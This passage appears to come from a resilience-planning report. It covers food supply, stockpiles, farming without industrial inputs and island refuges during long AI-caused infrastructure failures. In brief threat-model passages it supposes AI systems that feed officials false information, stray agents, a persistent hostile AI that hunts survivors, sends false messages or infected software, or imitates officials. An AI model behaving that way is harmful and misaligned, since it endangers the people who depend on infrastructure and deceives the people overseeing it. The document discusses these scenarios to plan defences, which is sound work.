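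Neither method works for the public, because a code that a million people know isn't secret and that many people can't ring back. Computers can use a digital signature instead. The sender creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but can't forge a new one. A common type is 512 bits long, so it adds less than two seconds to a message at 300 bits per second. People with wind-up radios can't check signatures, but the laptops in a shortwave network could do so offline if someone had installed the right public key beforehand and nobody had tampered with the laptops.

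Paper instructions reduce the number of messages that people have to trust. A leaflet delivered in advance can list where to get water, when and on which frequency officials will broadcast, which noticeboard to check if a broadcast seems odd, and which orders officials will never give by radio alone. But leaflets go out of date and can't cover every surprise, and forgers can print convincing copies.

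All these checks confirm who sent an order, but a genuine official may still be acting on false information, perhaps from an AI assistant that someone has tampered with. Checks should therefore be stricter for orders that could do more harm if they were wrong. One code might be enough for a crew to turn down a pump, since the crew can turn it up again. Reconnecting an isolated network, or energising a line that people may be working on, should need two named officials and two separate channels. Strict checks will sometimes delay a genuine order, so the plan should set out what the crew does in the meantime. If people may be working on a line, the crew should leave it switched off until the order is confirmed.

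## Feeding people when supply chains stop

Leaflets can tell people where to collect food, but someone still has to deliver it there. The obstacles change as an outage goes on. In the first days, shops have plenty of food but struggle to sell it, and drinking water is hard to find. Over weeks and months, a city depends on lorries to bring in stocks held elsewhere. After a year without industry, farmers have no fertiliser, pesticides or diesel left, and harvests shrink.

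### What a household needs for three days

The British government has been urging people to keep enough canned food, bottled water and cash for three days of disruption (Ma, 2026, *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages*). Aid agencies commonly plan rations at 2,100 kilocalories (kcal) per person a day, so a family of four needs 25,200 kcal for three days. That is 79 tins of baked beans at 320 kcal each, or 13 jars of peanut butter at 2,000 kcal each. Eating only one of these would be monotonous, but a mix of tins, nuts, oat biscuits and other energy-dense foods fits in a cupboard. The food should be edible cold, because rice and pasta need water and a working stove.

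Without power, a closed fridge keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about two days, so it makes sense to eat that food first. In Venezuela's blackout of March 2019, a 60-year-old woman in Caracas told VICE News that she had handed out her food so it wouldn't go to waste. She also had no water, because electric pumps supplied it.

People need a greater weight of water than of food. The family needs 36 litres for three days at three litres each per day for drinking, or 120 litres at ten litres each, which also covers cooking and some washing. A city of a million people needs 3,000 tonnes of drinking water a day. Carrying it would take 120 lorries of 25 tonnes, nearly five times as many as a basic ration of wheat would need. A city short of diesel should therefore keep its water pumps running before it tries to deliver water by road.

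### Panic buying in November 2026

Americans stocked up on emergency supplies after the outages of November 2026, even though the outages hit email, flights and banks and had little to do with food. Ma reports that more shoppers were buying emergency supplies at Costco and Walmart, and quotes an analyst who blamed the outages and "apocalyptic concerns" on social media. *Walmart shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies after series of tech outages* (Mion, 2026) lists propane, bottled water and camping gear among the purchases. CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* adds generators and canned goods. Even an official at FEMA, the federal agency for disaster response, took out extra cash. An analyst's note and a retailer's statement are weak evidence for the size of the surge, but they show that people can start stockpiling before anything has happened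 to the food supply.

Shops can run out even if only a minority of households stock up. Suppose a town's shops hold four days of normal sales, and lorries bring another day's worth each morning. If 30% of households each try to buy an extra two weeks of food on the same day, they add 4.2 days' worth of demand to that day's ordinary sales. The shops have five days' worth to sell and customers want 5.2, so the shelves are bare by evening even though every lorry arrived. If those households had spread the extra purchases over ten weeks, sales would have risen by only 6%.

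Governments that want people to hold supplies should therefore ask them to buy a few extra tins a week in normal times. Poorer households may not be able to afford even that, and they also can't afford to stock up all at once when a crisis begins. A council could keep boxes of food for them.

Purchase limits help only if someone enforces them, so a limit applied at the till works better than a sign on the shelf. Grist's *Panic buying ahead of the winter storm isn’t preparedness* describes American shoppers in early 2026 ignoring signs that told them to take only one. Shops may need to enforce limits more often in future, since *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a prediction that outages like November's will become routine.

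### Selling food without computers

A cyberattack in France had already left supermarket shelves empty that autumn (Klawans, 2026, *Supermarkets present a new opportunity for hackers*). Attackers then hit the refrigeration systems of hundreds of supermarkets and other shops in five European countries, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026). Shops lost food, and IKEA in Belgium threw some away as a precaution. The EU's commissioner for agriculture and food called the refrigeration attack a deliberate attempt to disrupt the food supply, but said that food security was not under threat. That seems fair when only refrigeration fails, because flour, tinned food and oil don't need it, and a chain that keeps a paper list of which goods will spoil first can sell or give those away in time.

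Payment is harder to replace. Ivanov (2022) points out that a blackout harms a company's finances by stopping electronic payments, as well as closing its warehouses. Some card terminals can store a payment and send it when the connection returns, though they still need electricity. The shop or the bank bears the loss if the customer's account is empty. Sweden's central bank and the payment industry set July 2026 as the deadline for making offline card payments possible for essentials such as food and medicine.

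Cash still works in a blackout, but it moves only from customers to shops. If a town's residents hold £25 each on average and spend £6 a day on food, nearly all their cash will be in shops' tills after four days. Shops could return some of it by paying wages in cash. They could also keep a credit book for customers they know, though supermarket staff know few customers by name.

A simpler method for the first week is to pack identical bags of food and sell them at the door for one round price. Staff don't need a till or a price list, customers stay out of a dark shop, and everyone gets the same amount. If the outage goes on, the council can pay for the bags and hand them out free.

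These methods would also help in the second planning case, a long network shut-off with the power still on. Depots that stopped receiving orders could repeat the previous week's deliveries, and drivers could bring back handwritten notes of what ran short.

### How much food a city needs

Wheat contains about 3,400 kcal per kilogram, so giving a million people 2,100 kcal each per day would take about 620 tonnes of wheat a day. That would fill 25 lorries carrying 25 tonnes each.

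This is a smaller job than supplying the city normally, because ordinary groceries contain a lot of water and packaging. If each lorry makes a 400-kilometre round trip and burns 35 litres per 100 kilometres, the fleet uses 3,500 litres of diesel a day. One tanker carrying 35,000 litres would fuel it for ten days.

The figure of 620 tonnes a day assumes that people eat the whole grain. Making white flour removes about a quarter of it, which raises the requirement to about 770 tonnes, or 31 lorries. Milling 620 tonnes a day at roughly 80 kilowatt-hours a tonne takes about two megawatts around the clock, so flour mills should be among the first customers engineers reconnect. Without a mill, people can soak and boil the grain, but every household would need fuel to cook it.

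Distributing the food takes more organising than transporting it. With 200 distribution points, each serves 5,000 people and receives about three tonnes a day. If households of two or three people collect a week's ration at a time, each household carries home about 11 kilograms, and each point serves just under 300 households a day. Schools could manage that with a few volunteers and a paper register. A person can survive on wheat for some weeks, but the ration soon needs beans, oil and a source of vitamins, and babies need different food from the first day.

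### Venezuela and a model of the food chain

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to model such a chain. It uses a system-dynamics model, which tracks how quantities such as fuel in tanks and food in warehouses affect one another over time. The model covers five kinds of infrastructure: the electric grid, liquid fossil fuels, the internet, transport and the human workforce.

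An invented example shows why it helps to model all five together. A warehouse outside the city of a million holds 90 days of wheat. It has enough electricity to load 25 lorries a day but only enough diesel for 20 trips. Without the internet, dispatchers can organise 18, and just 15 drivers turn up. The city gets 375 tonnes a day, or about 1,270 kcal per person. At that rate the warehouse would take 149 days to empty, so people would go hungry for months while it still held food. Extra diesel would not help because the shortage of drivers limits deliveries. Feeding drivers' families first might help, since hungry drivers stay at home and deliveries fall further.

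Blouin and colleagues checked their model against the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019 and report that it has predictive validity. Electricity failed across most of the country on 7 March and stayed off or intermittent for a week, with further cuts afterward, according to LatinNews' *Anatomy of a catastrophic blackout* (2019). Caracas Chronicles' *Amid the Blackouts, Remaining Businesses Barely Survive* (2019) describes a small supermarket in El Vigía, a city that had only a couple of hours of electricity a day. The voltage was too low to start a fridge, poor telecommunications reduced sales, and the shop's generator broke down twice in three weeks. The article cites an estimate that the March blackouts cost the country's food sector $210 million.

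The power cuts also hurt farms by reducing the water pumped to the rural states where most of the remaining farming was done. By April farmers had sown 17,500 hectares of rice, a third of the previous year's area. The blackouts were only one cause. A fruit seller told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that farmers in his home state had no seeds and that the river they irrigated from was drying up. The government had nationalised the farm-supply business nine years earlier, and analysts said it had not been importing seeds, fertiliser or pesticides.

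Venezuela is an imperfect test of the model. A model that matches events there could still be wrong about a rich country, which starts with fuller warehouses but relies more on software to run them. Venezuela's neighbors were also still functioning. The match is some reason to trust the model on how shortages of power, fuel and transport combine in a partial failure, but much less reason to trust it on a worldwide loss of power.

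### Two ways of holding a national stockpile

Switzerland and Finland have both kept large food reserves for decades, and they organise them differently.

| | Switzerland | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the stock | Companies that import or sell staple foods, under a legal duty | A state agency, at sites around the country |
| Roughly how much | Three to four months of staples such as bread wheat, rice, sugar and cooking oil | At least six months of grain |
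| Who pays | Consumers, through charges on the goods | Energy users, through a levy |
| Main advantage | Food is varied and already in the commercial chain | Grain lasts longer, and the state controls it directly |
| Main weakness in a long blackout | Stock records may be on company computers | Most of it needs milling |

The Swiss system is better suited to an outage of a few weeks because companies rotate the stock through normal trade and already know how to deliver it. Finland's grain would give a government more time in a longer crisis, as long as mills and bakeries have power. Officials in either country would want a monthly printout of what is stored where. Both countries also hold some supplies for farmers, including nitrogen fertiliser in Switzerland and seed grain in Finland, which would become valuable in the second year of a crisis.

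According to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), the world's food reserves typically last four to seven months. Larger reserves would last longer, but building them means taking food off the market, which could raise prices for people who already struggle to afford enough to eat. Animal feed is another reserve, and it costs nothing to create because farmers already feed livestock large quantities of maize and soybeans, much of which people could eat instead.

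### Farming without industrial inputs

A stockpile of this size would run out before a second harvest. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much farmers could grow after a global catastrophic infrastructure loss (GCIL). They fitted a statistical model to data on yields, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery for a worldwide grid of cells about nine kilometres across, allowing for climate and soil. They then reduced the farming inputs in the model and calculated the new yields.

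Phase 1 is the first year, when farmers still have some stocks:

- Fertiliser: the factories stop without gas and electricity, and the nitrogen left over from earlier years covers about 12% of a normal year's use.
- Pesticides: production stops too, and Moersdorf and colleagues assume that farmers have a similarly small reserve.
- Irrigation: electric and diesel pumps stop at once. If a district irrigates 60% of its cropland and pumps supply three-quarters of that, only 15% still gets water.
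- Fuel: tractors and combine harvesters keep running on stored diesel.

In phase 2 the stocks are gone, and farmers rely on human and animal labour. The only added nitrogen comes from the manure of draught cattle. There is one animal for every five hectares, and each animal supplies 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, so each hectare gets eight kilograms. European wheat often receives well over 100 kilograms per hectare.

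| Crop | Yield loss in phase 1 | Yield loss in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybean | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air. Their yields depend most on machinery, so the large loss comes when the diesel runs out. Wheat yields fall early because wheat depends heavily on nitrogen fertilizer. In the model, going from the highest nitrogen use to the lowest cuts wheat yields by 45% if nothing else changes.

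| Region | Average yield loss |
|---|---|
| Africa | About 26% over both phases, with little difference between them |
| Asia | About 32% over both phases, with little difference between them |
| Europe and South America | About 25% in phase 1 and 44% in phase 2 |
| North America and Oceania | About 30% in phase 1 and almost 48% in phase 2 |

Some regions could lose much more than the averages suggest. Yields could fall by up to 75% in Central Europe and some other heavily industrialised farming regions. African farms would lose least, mainly because many of them already use few inputs and have low yields.

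Moersdorf and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger, since they had no worldwide data on seeds, tools or farmers' knowledge. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, was a 60% drop. Their method also tends to underestimate losses because it predicts the yield of a German farm without inputs partly from farms elsewhere that already manage without them. Those farms have suitable seed, trained oxen and people who have done the work all their lives. However, soil that farmers have fertilised for years keeps some nutrients, which would reduce losses in the first harvest.

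The fuel assumption is also optimistic. The world has about 147 million tonnes of diesel in stock (oil equivalent), and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so full mechanisation in phase 1 would take about three-quarters of the diesel. Moersdorf and colleagues leave the petrol for essential transport, but most lorries and backup generators burn diesel, so hospitals and waterworks would compete with farms for it.

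### Enough food, in the wrong places

The world grows roughly 2.9 billion tonnes of cereals a year, or nearly a kilogram per person per day, which provides about 3,300 kcal. A 45% fall in production would leave about 1,800 kcal. Soybeans, potatoes, vegetables and other crops would add to that, so there might be just enough to give everyone 2,100 kcal a day if farmers fed almost none of the harvest to animals and little of it spoiled.

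Food is very unlikely to be shared evenly. The surplus would be in farming regions, far from many large cities. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that global trade largely stops, but that farmers still receive supplies and food still reaches people locally. Governments could make matters worse by banning exports, which can leave people hungry even when enough food exists. Some islands grow more food than they eat, but they couldn't send the surplus elsewhere without ships.

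### Testing the proposed remedies

| Remedy | How soon it helps | Labour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legumes such as beans and clover | The next season or later | Moderate | Strong on ordinary farms |
| More planted land | One season for pasture, years for forest | High | Strong that it works, weak on speed |
| Wood ash | The next sowing | Low, but scattered | Good, for small amounts |
| Draught animals | Months of training | High | Strong historically; few trained animals in rich countries |
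| Wood gas | Weeks to months per engine | High | Strong from the Second World War, when factories still worked |
| Farming near cities | One season | Very high | Partial |

Legumes add nitrogen to the soil, the nutrient in shortest supply, and people can eat beans and peas directly. Clover adds more nitrogen but takes up a field that could have grown food. The decision to plant legumes has to come in the first year, while lorries can still deliver the seed.

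If wheat yields fall by 48%, a country must plant 92% more land to harvest the same amount, and the extra land is usually poorer. Seed also takes a larger share of the harvest. Sowing a hectare takes about 150 kilograms of wheat, which is 4% of a 3.5-tonne harvest but 8% of a 1.8-tonne one. Seed is a bigger problem for maize, because most farmers buy hybrid seed, and grain saved from those plants yields less when sown.

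Wood ash contains phosphorus and potassium but almost no nitrogen, which escapes when the wood burns. A household that burns ten kilograms of wood a day produces about 36 kilograms of ash a year, containing perhaps 0.4 kilograms of phosphorus. A two-tonne wheat harvest from one hectare removes about seven kilograms of phosphorus, as much as about 20 households' ash supplies in a year. Ash is worth spreading on a garden, but households don't produce enough of it to replace manufactured fertiliser on farmland.

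The world has about 1.4 billion cattle, far more than it would need for ploughing, but most have never worn a yoke. People would slaughter most livestock in the first year to save feed, so they would first have to pick out the animals suited to work.

An adapted engine can run on wood gas, which is made by heating wood with too little air to burn it fully. Hundreds of thousands of European vehicles ran on it during the Second World War. About three kilograms of dry wood replace a litre of fuel, so a farm that uses 80 litres of fuel per hectare needs about 240 kilograms of wood per hectare, cut into small pieces. The gas contains carbon monoxide, which can kill anyone who runs the engine in a closed shed.

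Farming near cities reduces the need for transport. At a yield of two tonnes per hectare, a city of a million people would need about 113,000 hectares of wheat, the area of a circle with a radius of 19 kilometres. If farmers can sow only a third of the land with wheat, the radius grows to 33 kilometres, which is within reach of a horse and cart. If one person with hand tools can manage half a hectare, the work would take about 226,000 people, nearly a quarter of the city. Using draught cattle would require far fewer people, but the city would need about 23,000 trained animals.

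Each of these methods has worked somewhere, but nobody has tried them all at once, at short notice, with a modern population that mostly doesn't farm. Cuba came closest in the 1990s, when it lost most of its imported fuel, fertiliser and pesticides after the Soviet Union collapsed. Farmers went back to using oxen, and city people planted vegetables on vacant plots. Cubans lost weight even though the country still had some electricity and could still import food.

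## Using islands and self-reliant regions as a fallback

Cuba got through the 1990s without most of its usual imports, and some other islands would start in a much stronger position. Australia and New Zealand each produce several times as much food as their people eat. Either might become an island refuge, meaning an island, usually a country, prepared to sustain its people and help others recover after a global catastrophe. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) argues that isolated refuges could keep some people alive in many kinds of catastrophe and let them rebuild civilisation. But most of the research on islands has been about pandemics and nuclear winter, and only some of the advantages it identifies would carry over to a failure caused by AI.

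### Refuges from pandemics and nuclear winter

An island can keep a disease out by closing a few ports and airports. Turchin and Green (2019), in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, give the example of American Samoa, which quarantined arrivals during the 1918 flu and did not have a single death from it. During Covid-19, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people and other places 194.3, according to Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*

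Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders across nine areas covering location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland. All the others were well behind, including fairly rich countries such as Japan and Malta. A follow-up based on 14 indicators, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), produced the same top three, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58 out of 1.

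Boyd and Wilson then turned to nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Southern islands should suffer less because the surrounding ocean keeps temperatures steadier. They applied published crop models to 38 island nations to find which could still produce 2,200 kcal per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. In the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, only five could. The figures below come from the preprint of *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, and some changed slightly in peer review.

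| Country | Normal food production (kcal per person per day) | In the worst nuclear winter | Extra people it could then feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

The comparison covered 13 factors, including food, energy, manufacturing, access to trade, political stability and health security. Australia again had the best average rank, with New Zealand second and Iceland third. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands could feed themselves, but they have too little manufacturing to keep an industrial society going without trade.

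### New Zealand without imports

A country can do well on all these indicators and still fail, as Boyd and Wilson found when they looked at New Zealand more closely. Even in the worst nuclear winter, the milk powder that New Zealand normally exports could supply about 90% of its people's calories, so food is not its main problem. But farmers and dairies need fuel and machine parts that the country doesn't make. It closed its only oil refinery in 2022. Its internet traffic depends on four undersea cables, and much of its data depends on two international cloud companies.

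Boyd and Wilson fear that New Zealand would slowly decline as refined fuel ran down, parts failed that nobody could replace, and people stopped cooperating. They think it could end up farming at an 18th-century level. Others have been more hopeful. The philosopher Toby Ord found it hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology intact, and Turchin and Green thought it might sustain mid-20th-century technology. But New Zealand also imported oil and machinery at that time, so Boyd and Wilson's view seems more realistic unless the country prepares. They admit that some earlier studies, including their own, may have paid too little attention to trade.

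Make Lemonade's *NZ one of few island nations with enough food* (2023) reports Wilson's view that New Zealand is less resilient than it was at the time of a 1980s study of nuclear war, because it now depends more on imported diesel and digital infrastructure.

In 2026, conflict in the Middle East prompted New Zealand's government to set up a diesel reserve. Xinhua's *New Zealand activates strategic diesel reserve amid supply risks* (2026) reports that contractors refurbished two storage tanks in just over three months, with up to NZ$21.6 million of public money. The reserve of about 90 million litres equals roughly nine days of the country's normal diesel use, according to New Zealand Government's *Government welcomes new diesel storage* (2026). The agreement runs until August 2027, after which the fuel company that owns the diesel will add any left over to its ordinary stock (Xinhua's *New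 Zealand extends strategic diesel reserve to August 2027* (2026)).

A nine-day diesel reserve would cover a few late tankers. If rationing cut diesel use to a tenth of normal, the reserve would last 90 days. A year at that rate would take 365 million litres, about four times the reserve. Fuel companies' own stocks would help, but a country that expected to lose trade for years would need another source of fuel.

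### Small islands, large islands and mainland regions

Turchin and Green also considered much smaller places. They estimate that the world has around a million islands but think only a few would make good refuges, and they describe 15. One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with about 45 residents, 3,000 sheep and no airport. A small group might survive there for a very long time, but it could do little for anyone else. The islands have no large trees, so people might not be able to build a ship to leave. For rebuilding, Turchin and Green suggest large islands with universities, natural resources and armed forces, such as New Zealand, Japan and Iceland.

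Although they advocate island refuges, they also concede that islands help only in "rather weak catastrophes". They guess that people could survive on islands in less than 1% of all possible catastrophes, but the number means little because nobody can count possible catastrophes.

Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents, 75 from a database search and 77 from experts. They sorted the hazards into three groups: a sudden loss of sunlight, biological catastrophes, and the global catastrophic infrastructure loss (GCIL) described earlier. Australia came up most often as a resilient country, and it was the only one the documents named directly for all three groups. But Jehn and colleagues conclude that no place is a complete refuge. Even Australia depends on imported fuel, medicine and fertiliser.

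A count of mentions partly reflects which countries researchers have studied. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that a small group wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, and Boyd is one of their co-authors. The documents rarely discuss large cyberattacks, and the review does not treat AI as a separate hazard. Its list of countries is a reasonable starting point but weak evidence about AI.

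The trade-offs in the review are more useful to a planner:

- Isolation keeps disease out, but it also keeps help away when infrastructure fails.
- A large industrial base can make spare parts and unusual foods, but it relies more on digital systems and complex supply chains.
- High-yield farms produce a bigger surplus, but they lose more when fertiliser and pesticides run out.
- Closely connected grids can support each other, but failures can spread between them, and newer grids are harder to run by hand.

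A refuge from infrastructure loss therefore doesn't have to be an island. Jehn and colleagues suggest Switzerland and Uruguay, whose hydropower supports a stable grid without imported fuel. They inferred this themselves, since none of the documents names either country for this hazard. Mainland regions have also served as pandemic refuges. Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes how China and Western Australia kept Covid-19 out for long periods while trading extensively with the rest of the world.

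### Which advantages carry over to AI

Distance protects an island much less from harmful software than from a virus, which needs a carrier and can be stopped by quarantining travellers. Software crosses the Pacific by cable in less than a tenth of a second, and an island's computers already run many of the same programs as everyone else's. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 reached Australia shortly after 2 p.m. on a Friday, when most office computers were on.

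The closest equivalent to closing the border is disconnecting the country's cables and satellite links. New Zealand has only four undersea cables, so it could do much of this quickly, but it would lose any service that runs on computers abroad. Disconnecting might also come too late. People infected with a virus usually fall ill within days or weeks, but malware can go unnoticed in a network for years, and disconnecting doesn't remove it.

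The sea still slows down physical threats. Turchin and Green imagine a large drone army that attacks people indiscriminately because of a wrong command or a computer virus. People on a remote island without robots might survive until the drones ran out of batteries, fuel or ammunition.

A food surplus is as useful when infrastructure is disrupted as in a nuclear winter, and probably easier to maintain, because the weather stays normal. If all food production fell by 48%, roughly the long-term crop loss estimated earlier for Oceania without industrial inputs, Australia would still have about 6,700 kcal per person per day and New Zealand about 5,000. This is only a rough check, because the loss estimate covers four crops and New Zealand's surplus is mostly milk, which needs power for milking, cooling and drying. But New Zealand makes some of its own nitrogen fertiliser, and Jehn and colleagues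 think the phosphorus already in its soil could last for years or decades.

Local electricity also helps. Most of New Zealand's comes from water, wind and underground heat, and its hydro stations could restart the grid after a total blackout. However, a country that produces plenty of energy overall can still lack transport fuel. Australia produces 320% of the energy it uses, mainly because it exports so much coal and gas, but its lorries still depend on imported fuel. New Zealand produces 76%, and most of the shortfall is oil, which its tractors and lorries need.

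Dependence on imported electronics would do more damage in a long loss of trade than in a short outage. None of the three top-ranked islands could replace the advanced chips in its phones, power stations and tractors. A grid might run well for a year after trade stopped and then deteriorate as its controllers failed.

Boyd and Wilson measured communication by the share of people who use the internet, so Iceland, at 99%, ranked highest. For AI disruption, that indicator should arguably be reversed, because a country where everyone relies on the network has more to lose if it fails or becomes hostile. Reversing it would leave the top three in the same order, since it is only one of many indicators, but a ranking made for AI would need new ones. These could include how long the power grid can run by hand and whether phone calls within the country work without computers abroad. Health security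 would matter less than in a pandemic, but political stability and trust would matter just as much, because people have to accept rationing.

### When an island refuge would help

| Scenario class | Would an island refuge help? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack | Sometimes | Attackers can reach an island online, but an island they spare could help others |
| Stray agent | Rarely | The trouble usually ends within days |
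| Faulty change | Rarely | The island has probably installed the same software |
| Loss of an AI service | Rarely | The island may use the same provider |
| Deliberate shut-off | Yes, if the island has prepared | Its own food and electricity could last through months without trade |
| Persistent AI | Perhaps for a time | The AI may be able to reach the island or exploit its contact with others |

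An island refuge is most useful when the cause of a disaster has ended but the damage lasts so long that trade does not recover. An attack that destroyed transformers on several continents could lead to a global catastrophic infrastructure loss (GCIL), even if investigators removed every trace of the attacker within a week. An island with power and food could keep its factories and universities open while other places rebuilt.

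An island may not be free to keep its networks on if other governments have deliberately shut theirs down to contain an AI. Any working data centres there would be a gap in the containment, so those governments would probably insist that the island disconnect too. Its hydro stations could keep running, but its people would have to manage without most data services, possibly for months.

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) describes building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that people in the refuge will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover in ways that other survivors could not. He thinks a refuge would not protect people from runaway AI, because such a powerful hostile force would have little trouble destroying any survivors.

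Turchin and Green are slightly more hopeful. They suggest that a hostile AI might not find it worth the effort to hunt down small groups in remote places that posed no immediate threat, though they add that its calculation might change over time. Even if they are right, their argument applies better to the 45 people on Kerguelen than to New Zealand. A country that keeps its industry and helps others rebuild is far more likely to look like a threat. It also has to communicate with the people it helps, which gives the AI a chance to send false messages or infected software.

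An island is therefore a poor fallback against an AI that people can't stop. It makes more sense if people can regain control only by shutting down so much infrastructure that recovery takes years.

### Turning a suitable island into a prepared one

Australia and New Zealand are suitable refuges, but neither has prepared to serve as one. Boyd and Wilson listed dozens of possible measures for New Zealand and stressed that these were not yet recommendations. In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (2025), they identify the loss of trade as the country's most important weakness and include failures of advanced AI among its possible causes. They want a law that defines basic needs, such as water, food and energy, and requires the country to meet them in a global catastrophe. They also call for "Plan B" systems that can provide a bare minimum when the main ones fail.

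Farm fuel should come early in that plan. Besides storing diesel, a country can make biodiesel from oilseeds or animal fat. If a hectare of rapeseed yields about 1,000 litres of biodiesel and a farm uses 80 litres of fuel per hectare, farmers would have to give up about 8% of their cropland to fuel all of it. The country would also need an oil press, a processing plant and a supply of methanol, and it would have to build the plant while it could still import the equipment.

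Spare parts need a similar calculation. If a country's waterworks use 1,000 pump controllers and 3% of them fail each year, a five-year stock would be 150. Engineers should test the spares, load them with working software and store them unconnected, so that a network fault can't damage them too. Where parts are too expensive to store, a workshop can practise repairing the old ones or fitting a simple switch instead.

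Manuals have to be available offline and inside the country, along with copies of the software that utilities need for rebuilding. Technicians can't reach repair guides on foreign websites once the international internet cables are off. New Zealand would need copies on both of its main islands in case the ferries between them stopped.

Shipping agreements would let neighbours share supplies. Australia and New Zealand could agree in advance not to ban exports to each other, and decide which ships would sail, who would fuel them and how to pay without banks. Crews would need paper charts, and ports would need a way to unload without their usual computers. One ship with 20,000 tonnes of wheat could feed a million people for about a month. Trade between the two countries wouldn't be enough to solve their fuel problem, because both import most of their refined fuel.

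A refuge also needs a duty to help others recover. The New Daily's *The safest place on Earth in a global catastrophe* (2026) cites the proposal by Jehn and colleagues that Australia and New Zealand serve as "anchor points" for the rest of the world, for example by hosting food stockpiles and seed banks. After an AI-caused failure, clean copies of software might be even more valuable, and a refuge could deliberately keep them offline, like the copy that saved Maersk by luck. It could also send engineers who had kept a grid running. Leaders under pressure at home might break a promise to help, but a treaty that other countries had helped pay for would be harder to ignore.

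In a discussion of the 2022 study, Boyd suggested preparing at least two island refuges in different hemispheres, because a single disaster could disable one. For disruptions caused by AI, it matters more that the islands use different software and equipment suppliers. Iceland and New Zealand are on opposite sides of the world, but a faulty update could disable infrastructure in both if they use the same software.

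### Who pays, who gets in and who is left out

Refuges raise a question of fairness because the best candidates are already rich, stable and well fed, and the money might do more good somewhere poorer. One answer is that their own taxpayers should fund whatever mainly benefits them. Boyd and Wilson suggest borrowing for this, so that future citizens who benefit also pay. Outside donors would then pay only for stocks and services meant for everyone. Many of the measures are also useful in lesser crises. A financial meltdown or major pandemic could also cut off trade abruptly, according to a Toda Peace Institute policy brief.

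Islanders may not want to host a refuge for the world. Boyd and Wilson raised this possibility in their 2020 study, and the question remains largely open. They report that 56–63% of New Zealanders in a later survey supported new institutions to manage global catastrophic risks, but people who support better planning may not agree to host a refuge. A government should ask its people directly before it promises anything to others.

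Migration is the hardest issue. Turchin and Green write that a refuge might have to defend itself against refugees, because they could carry disease, and that New Zealand might block its runways to large aircraft. The disease argument doesn't apply to an AI-caused failure, because people wouldn't spread it by infection, and officials could inspect or confiscate the devices they brought. Food would still limit how many people New Zealand could take, but on the rough 48% assumption it could feed about six million more than it has now. Housing, water and public consent would probably limit the number sooner. The country could decide beforehand how many people it would take and how it would choose them.

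Turchin and Green also suggest selling places in a refuge to help pay for it, but this would turn a public safeguard into a private escape for the rich. They note that New Zealanders already resent foreigners who buy boltholes there. Much resentment of that kind would endanger a refuge that depends on local people to share food and accept rationing.

The most serious objection is that refuges leave out nearly everyone. On the same 48% assumption, Australia and New Zealand together could feed about 60 million extra people, less than 1% of humanity. Defenders can reply that if industry and knowledge survived in a few places, recovery would be faster everywhere. Beckstead is sceptical even of that, pointing out that after a food crisis or social collapse, refuges would add little to the world's remaining people, resources and skills, though their isolation and ability to coordinate might be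 valuable.

Large countries shouldn't treat a distant refuge as a substitute for protecting their own people. Jehn and colleagues distinguish features a country can't change, such as being an island, from those it can, which include food reserves, manual controls, backup radio and the ability to restart the grid. A mainland region can improve all of the latter. It can start by asking which imports it couldn't do without for a year, the question that exposed New Zealand's weaknesses.

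## Choosing preparations that help in many AI scenarios

A country or utility can't afford to buy everything it would need to get through a year, and it can't know which kind of AI-caused failure will come first. Some preparations would help in nearly every case, while others would go unused unless something extreme happened.

The table rates how much each of eight preparations would help in each of the six scenario classes. "High" means the preparation could prevent much of the harm it is meant to address, "some" means it would help with part of the problem or only in some cases, and "little" means it would rarely matter. The ratings are judgements, and a planner who knows the local equipment should change any that don't fit.

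| Preparation | AI-assisted attack | Stray agent | Faulty change | Loss of an AI service | Deliberate shut-off | Persistent AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated running | High: cuts off the intruder | High: cuts off the agent | Some: crews can work by hand until the repair | High: staff can already work without AI | Some: replaces lost networks but not lost power | Some: helps keep the AI out, but may have no end date |
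| Black-start capacity | Some: few attacks black out a whole grid | Little: an agent can rarely reach a whole grid | Some: one bad update could stop many power stations | Little: the power usually stays on | High: engineers must restart any grid the authorities shut down | Some: the AI may disrupt the restart |
| Spare parts | Some: attackers sometimes ruin equipment | Little: the equipment usually survives | Some: spare controllers can run the old software | Little: nothing is broken | High: new parts may not arrive for months | High: clean parts can replace suspect ones |
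| Backup radio | High: attackers may control the phone network | Some: useful if the agent disrupts phones | High: a bad update can stop phone networks | Little: phones usually still work | High: it may be the only link left | Some: the AI may imitate officials |
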